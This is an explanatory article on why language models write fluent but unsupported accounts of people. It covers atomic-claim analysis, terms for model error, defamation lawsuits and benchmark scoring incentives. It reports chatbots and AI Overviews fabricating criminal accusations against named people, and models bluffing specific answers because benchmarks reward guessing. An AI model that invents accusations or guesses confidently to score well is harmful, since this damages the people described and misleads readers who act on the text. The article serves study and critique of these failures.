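# Ungrounded fluency in language model accounts of people and groups

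## What makes an account of a person or group supported

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use these chatbots to write biographies, customer profiles, case notes, and descriptions of groups such as the voters of a district or the nurses in a hospital. An account is any text that describes what a person or group is like or what happened to them. It is ungrounded when the prose is smooth, specific and confident but no evidence supports the details. Ungrounded accounts can look identical to those based on evidence, so a reader who has to act on an account needs some way to tell them apart other than how well they read.

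A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model on an enormous body of writing until it predicts the next token well. In use, the model ranks possible next tokens by their probability given the text so far, picks one of the more likely ones with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) gives the example "The dog barks at the", which might continue with "cat" or "postman". The likely continuation is often true, since far more texts put Paris than Berlin after "the capital of France is". But this basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true or whether any evidence for it exists.

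Biographies usually contain a birth year, a school and an anecdote or two, so a probable continuation of a biography contains them too, whether or not the training text held anything about the person. In a human writer, detail is at least a weak sign of knowledge, because inventing consistent dates takes effort and the writer risks getting caught. A model can produce an invented date as easily as a correct one. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compares one-sentence summaries that several early models wrote of a news article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen to run for mayor of London. Every summary was fluent and on topic, but one renamed him Nigel Goldsmith and made him the leader of a different party, and another had a "Zac Goldwin" seeking to become Labour's candidate.

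### True and supported

A reader can ask two things about any claim in an account. Is it true? And does the available evidence support it, meaning that a source, a record or some data either contains the claim or makes it clearly probable? In ordinary life the answers mostly go together, which is probably why people confuse the questions. Suppose an account describes an employee, and the reader has her personnel file:

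| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The account has her starting in 2009. So does the file, and she did. | The account has her starting in 2009. So does the file, because of a typing error. |
| **Unsupported** | The account gives her a history degree. The file has nothing on degrees, but she happens to have one. | The account gives her a history degree. The file has nothing on degrees, and she studied chemistry. |

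Published work includes examples of answers that are supported but false and of answers that are true but unsupported. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training text ended in September 2023 and which, when asked about the latest Summer Olympics, gives Tokyo in 2021. By the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris, so the model's answer was false, although it agreed with its training text. One of the Goldsmith summaries correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues call this a "factual hallucination".

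A claim can also lack support because the evidence contradicts it or because the evidence doesn't address it. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of test cases for summaries, includes an extreme example of contradiction in which the summary "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful to its source, a passage in which water has a smell. In accounts of people, missing evidence is more common than contradiction and harder to judge.

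An unsupported claim is a problem even when it happens to be true, because the reader cannot tell it from the unsupported claims that are false. How often such claims turn out to be true varies a great deal. In the 2020 study, when a summary added something that readers could not infer from the article, the addition was wrong more than 90% of the time. The models in that study were small by present standards, and more recent work has found different results.

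Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers from three small models to general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. Under their definitions, an answer fails on support if at least one of its claims does not follow from the reference. It fails on truth if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable statement that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails on support but passes on truth. Such answers were common enough to make the measurements unreliable. When prompted to check agreement with the reference, GPT-5.4, used as a judge (a model that labels another model's output), marked as hallucinated 381 answers that a human annotator had passed as correct. When prompted to check truth, it marked 76. With the same two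 prompts, the count for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 84 to 54. A published "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless readers know whether the judge was checking support or truth.

The results from 2020 and 2026 need not conflict. General-knowledge questions are about things that many documents mention, so the extra details a model adds have a fair chance of being right. When nobody has written about a person, any extra details the model adds can be true only by luck.

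### Ten claims about an archivist

Take an invented case. A user tells a chatbot three facts about a Ms Pell: she is the municipal archivist of a town, she has held the post since 2009, and she cycles to work. The user asks for a short profile and gets this:

> Ms Pell has been the town's archivist since 2009, and by now she knows its records well. She is a quiet woman who lives close enough to cycle to work. She trained as a historian and still prefers paper to screens. In 2014 she found the town's lost charter in a mislabelled box, and she calls it the proudest day of her career.

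The profile of Ms Pell can't usefully be judged as a whole, because parts of it are plainly right. Even a single sentence is often too large to judge as one unit. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measured the accuracy of model-written biographies, found that a sentence by ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. The paper split the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. An atomic claim is the smallest thing in a text that a reader can judge true or false by itself. The profile of Ms Pell contains about ten of them.

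| | Atomic claim | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is the town's archivist. | Stated | First fact |
| 2 | She has held the post since 2009. | Stated | Second fact |
| 3 | She cycles to work. | Stated | Third fact |
| 4 | She knows the town's records well. | Reasonably inferred | Long service in the job |
| 5 | She lives within cycling distance of the archive. | Reasonably inferred | She cycles there |
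| 6 | She is quiet. | Stereotype | A common picture of archivists |
| 7 | She prefers paper to screens. | Stereotype | The same picture |
| 8 | She trained as a historian. | Stereotype | A guess from her occupation |
| 9 | In 2014 she found the lost charter in a mislabelled box. | Invented | None |
| 10 | She calls it the proudest day of her career. | Invented | None |

The first five claims have support and the last five do not. The charter has the least support, though it is the best detail in the paragraph and the one a reader would be most likely to repeat.

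Some of these labels are debatable. A person can work in an archive for seventeen years and learn little about it, so claim 4 could be wrong, though most people would accept it. Claim 8 is harder to label. Many archivists presumably did study history, and someone who knew the profession might call the claim a fair inference. But the user's three facts fit an archivist with a law degree, or with no degree, just as well, so they don't support the claim. If Ms Pell later mentions that she did study history, claim 8 will have been true, but the profile still had no basis for it. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), which applies nearly the same four labels on a large scale, also labels each claim by the facts the user revealed, even where the person's full profile agrees with the guess.

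The number of claims depends on how the profile is split. Claim 9 could be four claims: the town's charter was lost, Ms Pell found it, she found it in 2014, and the box had the wrong label. The profile then has thirteen claims, and its supported share drops from 50% to 38% even though the text is the same. These percentages are useful for comparing accounts split in the same way, but much less useful on their own.

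### Evidence in the world, in hand, and about a population

A claim is supported or unsupported relative to a particular body of evidence. Min and colleagues build this into their measure by asking whether a given source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense. Assessing an account therefore starts with identifying what evidence, if any, could bear on it.

Readers can check claims about a politician or an actor against newspapers, court records and encyclopedias. These sources are incomplete, so a claim they do not mention may be true or false. When a search-based chatbot wrote that a man named Kang Ji-hwan had given money to various charities, annotators had to mark the claim as not supported because his Wikipedia page did not mention it, although he may well have given the money.

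Ms Pell's case is different because the only evidence about her is three facts from one conversation. In other cases, the evidence might be an interviewer's notes or a patient's file. A web search would find nothing about her or, worse, find another Ms Pell. But the writer had no other evidence, so the reader can check every claim against all of it. If the charter is not in that evidence, the model got it from somewhere else.

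An account of a group needs evidence about a population, which usually means a survey. Whether archivists as a body prefer paper to screens depends on what share of them do, and neither Ms Pell's habits nor a newspaper interview with one of her colleagues can establish that. Likewise, an account of one person usually needs evidence about that person, though a statistic about the group can sometimes be enough. If a good survey found that 80% of municipal archivists had trained as historians, it would justify writing that Ms Pell probably did, but not the profile's flat statement, which would be wrong about one archivist in five. If the figure were 99%, few people would object to the flat statement. There is no sharp cutoff between the two. For matters such as temperament or taste, though, a figure near 99% seems unlikely, and a model that writes "quiet" usually isn't relying on a survey anyway.

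### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit

The usual word for a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model is "hallucination", but papers define it differently. *FaithBench* lists two uses, for text that contradicts world knowledge and for text that departs from the model's input. Bang and colleagues would reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the training text or the input, and treat plain factual error as a separate problem. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online, complained in 2025 that people had made the word nearly worthless by using it for any mistake or imperfect summary. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the complaint on his weblog, had noticed the same drift. A model perceives nothing when it writes about Ms Pell, and it produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. The metaphor of hallucination wrongly suggests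 a lapse in normally accurate perception.

"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory, where it means confidently filling a gap with a false story. Applied to a model, it implies that the information is missing at that point. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes the term testable by defining it as a wrong output that persists whatever one changes at the time of asking. The paper contrasts this with semantic illusion, in which the model has the information but still goes wrong. People make the same kind of mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Rewording the question might correct a semantic illusion, but it would not supply missing information.

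The third name, "bullshit", is a technical term in philosophy. Harry Frankfurt used it in a 1986 essay for speech produced without regard to whether it is true, so bullshit need not be false. In the passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which does not, and they argue that a chatbot produces at least the soft kind. On this view, the model has no mistaken beliefs to correct, and its correct answers deserve as much suspicion as its wrong ones.

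Fisher thinks the comparison is broadly right but objects that indifference seems to require a mind. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anybody to be quiet. She proposes a definition that doesn't depend on mental states, under which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true. By this definition, a chatbot that checks its draft against an outside source is not bullshitting, even if the source is poor. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the label, arguing that it has implausible implications and hinders sensible teaching about these tools.

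Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three names. They argue that a metaphor fails if the two things are not alike enough, if it is unclear how their parts correspond, or if the thing borrowed from is itself obscure. They ask what anybody would lose by dropping mental metaphors here. A reader checking an account would lose little. "Bullshit" has an advantage over the other two names because it covers lucky guesses, but "unsupported" covers them too, without committing anyone to a theory of what happens inside the model.

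### Accounts and fiction

A novelist could print the paragraph about Ms Pell unchanged, and nobody would have grounds for complaint. Whether such text is acceptable depends on what the reader asked for and how the text is presented. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. The reply set it at a local event or garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and a soaked, good-natured Major climbing out. This would have been a fine reply to a request for a comic story, because somebody who asks for fiction does not expect reliable information. But Fisher had asked a factual question, so the reply was a false account of a living person.

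A summary can also omit a source's notice that its content is invented. In December 2024, Google's search page described the plot and directors of a film called *Encanto 2*. Willison traced the description to a wiki where fans post ideas for sequels, with a notice that these don't exist yet. Google's summary left out the notice and presented the film as scheduled for release in August 2024, which was already four months past.

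## False accounts of named people: the documented kinds

The story of John Major and the pond harmed nobody. Since 2023, chatbots and search engines have also described living people as embezzlers, sex offenders and murderers, and some of those people have sued. Their lawsuits are useful because they record exact wording and dates. But a complaint gives only one side's version, and a US judge ruling on a motion to dismiss (a defendant's request to end a case at the outset) must assume that version is true. Few of the cases below have gone past that stage.

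It helps to sort the cases by how the error arose, because different checks catch different errors.

| Kind of error | How it arises | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing lies behind the claim | A search for the event finds no trace of it |
| Merged identities | The claim belongs to someone with the same or a similar name | The source gives another first name, age, town or trade |
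| Misread source | A real document exists, but its content is different | Reading the passage in the document |
| Fabricated evidence | The article or speaker cited as proof does not exist | Looking for the article or the speaker |

One account can contain several of these errors. Outsiders have to infer the kind of error from the text, since only the company can see what its system retrieved.

### Invention

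Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker from Tennessee, sued Google in October 2025 over what its AI tools had written about him. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the 22 outputs he complains of, all from 14 August to 17 October 2025. According to one, he shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. According to others, he was convicted of assault in 2001, was convicted of violating a restraining order, and had an abused ex-wife, who Starbuck says never existed. He alleges that all 22 are fabricated, and Google does not contend that any of them is true. He also alleges that a woman approached him in 2025 to ask about assault accusations she had got from a Google tool.

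The crimes changed from one day to the next, which suggests that no document was behind them, since a misread document would tend to produce the same mistake each time. But four of the outputs made the same false claim, that Starbuck was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Meta chatbot had made this claim earlier. Starbuck sued Meta over it in the spring of 2025. News reports had to repeat the claim to explain the lawsuit, so Google's tools may have picked it up from them. This is a guess, but the possibility is one reason not to treat agreement between two chatbots as confirmation.

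A Google spokesperson, quoted by PPC Land, said the suit mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023". Bard was Google's first chatbot, and Starbuck had complained in December 2023 that it linked him to a white supremacist. The reply fits that episode better than the 22 outputs, which came a year and a half after Google replaced Bard with Gemini.

Starbuck's own case relies partly on chatbot output. He alleges that Google's AI generated admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe these admissions but disbelieve everything else the chatbot generated. Adams let the allegations stand because a claim only has to be possible at this stage. The admissions are weak evidence because a chatbot's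 account of its own past needs support, like any other account.

In 2023, ChatGPT invented an accusation against Mark Walters, an American radio host, and presented it as part of a summary of a real lawsuit. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked about the suit, which involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of fraud or embezzlement. There was no passage about him that ChatGPT could have misread.

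Walters sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2023. A Georgia judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. According to Adams, the court found that the circumstances in which Riehl received the text did not support the claim that a reasonable reader could have believed it. This finding is about how a reader would have taken the accusation, which was still false.

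### Merged identities

In December 2025 a First Nation north of Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the well-known Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read a Google summary about him. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), MacIsaac learned of the summary when they confronted him with it. By his account, it listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, and included a claim that he was on the national sex offender registry.

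None of this was true of MacIsaac. A *Globe and Mail* report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, traced the error to a summary that blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. The First Nation apologised publicly, and MacIsaac said Google had apologised too. A Google spokesperson told Global News that the company uses examples where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve them. MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the suit on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so no court has ruled on what happened.

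Models also merge the identities of separate companies, and the best-documented merger of any kind concerns a publishing house. In LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich examined two AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. They appeared in January 2026 when someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The first began with "Yes", described a firm known for dubious practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The second, six days later, gave Medienverlag24, a different firm, as another name for Verlagshaus24.

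The court compared the Overviews with the pages they linked to. None of those pages connected the publisher with the other firm, and the source listed first, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher. Google rightly pointed out that customers had complained online about the publisher, including about subscriptions they had paid for and not received. This partial basis made the rest of the text harder to catch, because a reader who looked up the complaints about customer service would have found some and might then have believed the false names too.

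The publisher sent Google a formal warning on 2 February, but similar text still appeared on 10 February. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. On 28 May the court issued an interim injunction against most of the disputed claims.

### A real source misread

Late in 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling their contracts. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), the customers said they had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River, but the attorney general had sued other companies, which TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* describes as solar-finance firms. The most likely explanation is that Google's system attached the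 wrong company to a real case.

According to the complaint, as Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* summarises it, none of the sources the Overview cited reported that the attorney general had ever sued Wolf River. Some Overviews also named four of the company's officers, who joined the suit. Wolf River's executives first tried Google's own tools for correcting errors, without success, then sued in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July Wolf River asked to have it sent back to state court.

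James Keene's defamation suit against Google provides a more detailed example of a misread source, though only from his side. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) quotes a May 2025 Overview, according to which Keene "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". According to the complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. A later Overview described him as sentenced to life for the murders of three women. In *Black Bird*, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison, so the system may have attributed the other man's story to him.

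Keene alleges that he complained to Google within days, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error. In June 2026, however, an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, this time naming the prison town. In September, another reported that he had received ten years in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. In his complaint, he disputes the mention of weapons, saying he was never charged with a gun crime. Bot Mutiny mentions no objection to the year, the length of the prison term or the marijuana. If those details are right, the Overview's statement contains one false atomic claim among several true ones, and a reader who judged it as a whole could easily accept it as true.

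### Fabricated evidence

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American digital rights group. In June 2026 its employee Josh Richman wrote a post, which Techdirt republished, reporting that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The articles covered subjects as different as police cameras and an American missing in Japan. EFF wrote to the site's listed contacts and got no answer. The site then published a story that quoted a nonexistent "Jared Cohen" as EFF's executive director.

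Richman suspects AI but leaves open whether a program or a person made up the names. Either way, a quotation from a named expert at a real organisation looks like evidence to a reader. In this case, checking the organisation's staff list would have exposed it.

Starbuck alleges something similar. In *Podcaster and Filmmaker Robby Starbuck Sues Google*, his lawyers at Dhillon Law Group claim that Google's AI invented news sources to back its accusations and linked to articles that do not exist. If so, a reader could have discovered the invention by clicking the links. The Munich Overview's error was harder to catch this way because its first source was a real page by a real law firm. A reader had to read the page to find that it didn't mention the publisher.

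### Correct details around a false accusation

The convictions attributed to MacIsaac were someone else's, but other parts of the biography were true of him. Keene really is the man from *Black Bird*, and the Munich publisher did have unhappy customers. In each case, a reader who already knew something about the subject would have recognised part of the account and probably trusted the rest more because of it.

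Correct details in a summary usually do little to show that its accusation is true. A correct detail supports an accusation only to the extent that the detail would be less likely to appear if the accusation were false. Suppose that a musician's career is correct in 95% of summaries that accuse him truly and in 90% of summaries that accuse him falsely. A correct career then multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so odds of 1 to 99 become only 1.06 to 99. A system that merges a famous musician with another man will usually still get the musician's career right, because most web pages about him cover it.

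If a summary gets an obscure fact about someone right, that is some evidence against invention, because the system probably had some material about that person. But mergers and misreadings also start from real material, so the fact does little to rule them out. Readers also tend to check what they already know, which seldom includes the accusation. Someone with only five minutes to check an account should check its worst claim rather than details like the birthplace.

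### Who answers for a false account

By late 2026, courts in the United States, Germany and China had given different answers, most of them provisional. None of the American cases above had produced a finding of liability against an AI company. OpenAI had won against Walters, and judges had let Starbuck's claim and part of Keene's go forward without deciding whether either man was right. In Germany, the Munich court held Google directly responsible because it regarded the Overview as Google's own statement, not a display of other people's pages. Google called the errors narrow and specific and said it would appeal. Four days after that ruling, a Berlin court decided a trademark case in Google's favour. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the Overviews in that case, about cheap imitations of branded perfumes, had stayed close to the search results they linked to. In China, the Hangzhou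 Internet Court dismissed a student's claim against the provider of a chatbot that had given wrong information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court held that a provider is liable only if it is at fault, and found no fault because this one had issued warnings and taken measures against such errors. The chatbot had not accused anyone, so the ruling is only a loose guide to how a Chinese court would treat a false accusation.

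The American cases depend largely on what the company knew. A public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to prove this about the people responsible for the statement, and it is unclear who those people are when a program wrote it. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Starbuck says he wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Adams thought this might be enough if the letters identified the false claims and reached the right people, but she had not seen them. She also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory at all, because Google had conceded the point for the purposes of its motion.

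The companies also rely on their disclaimers. In Keene's case, Google argued that its Overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact, because a notice warns that AI "may include mistakes". The argument has some force, since OpenAI's warnings helped its defence against Walters once it had proved that users saw them. Adams postponed the question because nobody had yet shown her which notice, if any, Starbuck's readers had seen.

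In Munich, Google argued that users know they must not trust AI text blindly and can check it against the links. The judges replied that the Overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to look further, and that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link behind it. Checking is still wise before a decision such as cancelling a contract, but the Canadian concert and Minnesota contract cases suggest that the judges were right about how people read. In both cases, by the plaintiffs' accounts, readers acted on the summary.

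## Why models supply detail they have no basis for

The Google summary about Ashley MacIsaac could have avoided the harm by leaving out the convictions or mentioning that two men shared the surname. Four things make models omit or qualify such details less often than a reader might expect: the statistics of the training text, how developers score models, the process inside a model that leads to an answer or a refusal, and the wording of the request. Each makes invention more likely in different cases.

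### Facts without a pattern

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which post-training turns into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained no errors.

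"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its co-authors. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the date three times and told to respond only if it knew, but it gave three different dates, all wrong. When asked for the title of his dissertation, three chatbots gave three different titles and years, all wrong, though ChatGPT named the right university.

The general argument is that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Imagine a quiz in which every item is a plausible statement. Half the items come from true text, the other half are false statements picked at random, and the task is to label each item "valid" or "error". Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above a cutoff, which Kalai and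 colleagues set at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. A model that almost never generated falsehoods would have to give them very low probabilities, so it would do well on the quiz. It follows that if some kind of fact makes the quiz impossible to do well, a model that imitates text about such facts will generate falsehoods. In symbols:

> error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − V/E − δ

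Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones. For birthdays, V/E is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of real text above it.

The factor of 2 comes from how the quiz counts mistakes. A false statement above the cutoff adds at least 1/E to the model's error rate but only 1/(2E) to the quiz error rate, because false statements make up half the quiz. A true statement below the cutoff also counts as a quiz mistake. If the model is calibrated, it puts as much probability below the cutoff as real text does. The few true statements there can account for very little of that probability, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.

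The argument does not apply to every model. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only recites its training text. But pretraining optimizes models to imitate human writing in general, which both of these do poorly.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose subject occurs only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

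This reasoning is about people the model never saw, not about the model forgetting people it saw once. Alan Turing noticed that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If one in five birthday statements concerns a person mentioned only that once, then about one in five further statements would concern someone absent from the text so far. A base model has no information about those people, but it still writes a date because a date usually follows "was born on", and that date is right about once in 365 tries.

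The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The facts have no pattern, so that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's.
- There is one way to write each fact.
- The training text contains no false statements, though it may contain admissions of ignorance.
- The questions people ask have the same distribution as those in the training text.
- The model is calibrated, in the sense of a small δ.

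The guarantee also needs a lot of data, because the full formula subtracts a correction that shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million birthday statements and about 18% for a hundred million. Real training text violates some of the assumptions, but Kalai and colleagues expect most violations, such as false statements or several ways of phrasing a fact, to raise the error rate. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

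Invented detail has other statistical causes besides rarity. Authors advertise their books and articles on web pages, CVs and publication lists, so few titles should appear only once in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text.

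When a model describes a person, it is most likely to invent details that follow no rule and that few documents record, such as exact dates, middle names, the titles of minor publications and the names of relatives. Models very rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents record it. If a model says that Ms Pell, the archivist, has a history degree, it is still guessing, but the guess is more likely to be right because many archivists have one.

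### Scoring that favours a guess

Post-training could in principle remove most of these errors by teaching the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests work against this. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". For example, guessing at 365 unknown birthdays produces, on average, one right answer and 364 wrong ones, which scores one point more than answering "I don't know" every time.

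Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a helpful-looking answer that contains invented facts.

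The effect shows up in two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt said that declining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer at least as many questions correctly, and its earlier score was lower because it declined more often.

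The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. They choose a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1−t) points for an error, so that guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version gives 2, a slip.) A guess with probability p then earns p − 3(1−p) on average:

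| Chance that the guess is right | Expected points, no penalty | Expected points, penalty of 3 | Points for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Penalties of this kind have existed in AI research for decades. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, and to do so in popular benchmarks instead of adding another hallucination test that developers can ignore. A model could then, like a person, guess in a quiz but not in a medical report.

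To show how accuracy scores discourage caution, they gave four leading models of 2025 a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined. The shares below follow from the published scores, with small rounding errors:

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
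|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave about thirty fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also seven fewer right ones. Most people who needed to rely on the answers would accept that loss, but a developer competing on accuracy would not, since accuracy fell for all four models.

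This is good evidence that the scores reward guessing. It is weaker evidence that the scores cause models to keep guessing, because nobody has trained two otherwise identical frontier models under the two scoring rules and compared them. One result from the same experiment suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for an error, all four models declined to answer more often, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero, which is worse than leaving every question blank. Stating the penalty doesn't help much if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

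Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs written to earn a point tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest answer might be "sometime in autumn", because benchmarks give no credit for vague answers. In a biography, training for tests would push a model hardest to guess where the text calls for a short, definite answer, such as a year, a sum of money or a job title.

### How often current models decline

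Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalise errors. It has 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, including law, health and business (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience* launch article, 2025). In the previous formula, this sets t at 0.5, so a model can expect to gain by guessing if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

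The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. People can easily misread this as meaning that half of all the model's answers are false.

The two readings differ widely in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of the 21 in every hundred that it didn't get right, or roughly 57%. But it got 79 of the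 91 questions it definitely answered right, or 87%.

The 87% figure is more useful for a well-documented subject, but the 57% is more relevant to somebody like Ms Pell, about whom the model has no information beyond the prompt, because it can't answer any question about her past correctly except by luck. The 57% is still only a rough guide. The benchmark's questions all have answers in authoritative sources, and a model may be more likely to decline a question about an unknown archivist than one about tax law that resembles many others it has seen.

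Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, though its name suggests it is a very small model, which presumably has little factual knowledge. A program that declined every question would score 0%. So a low rate shows that a model declines questions it can't answer, and readers also need its accuracy to find out how many of those there are.

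Results improved a lot within a year. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the lowest hallucination rate was a little under 30%. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but removing them should have made the newer scores worse.

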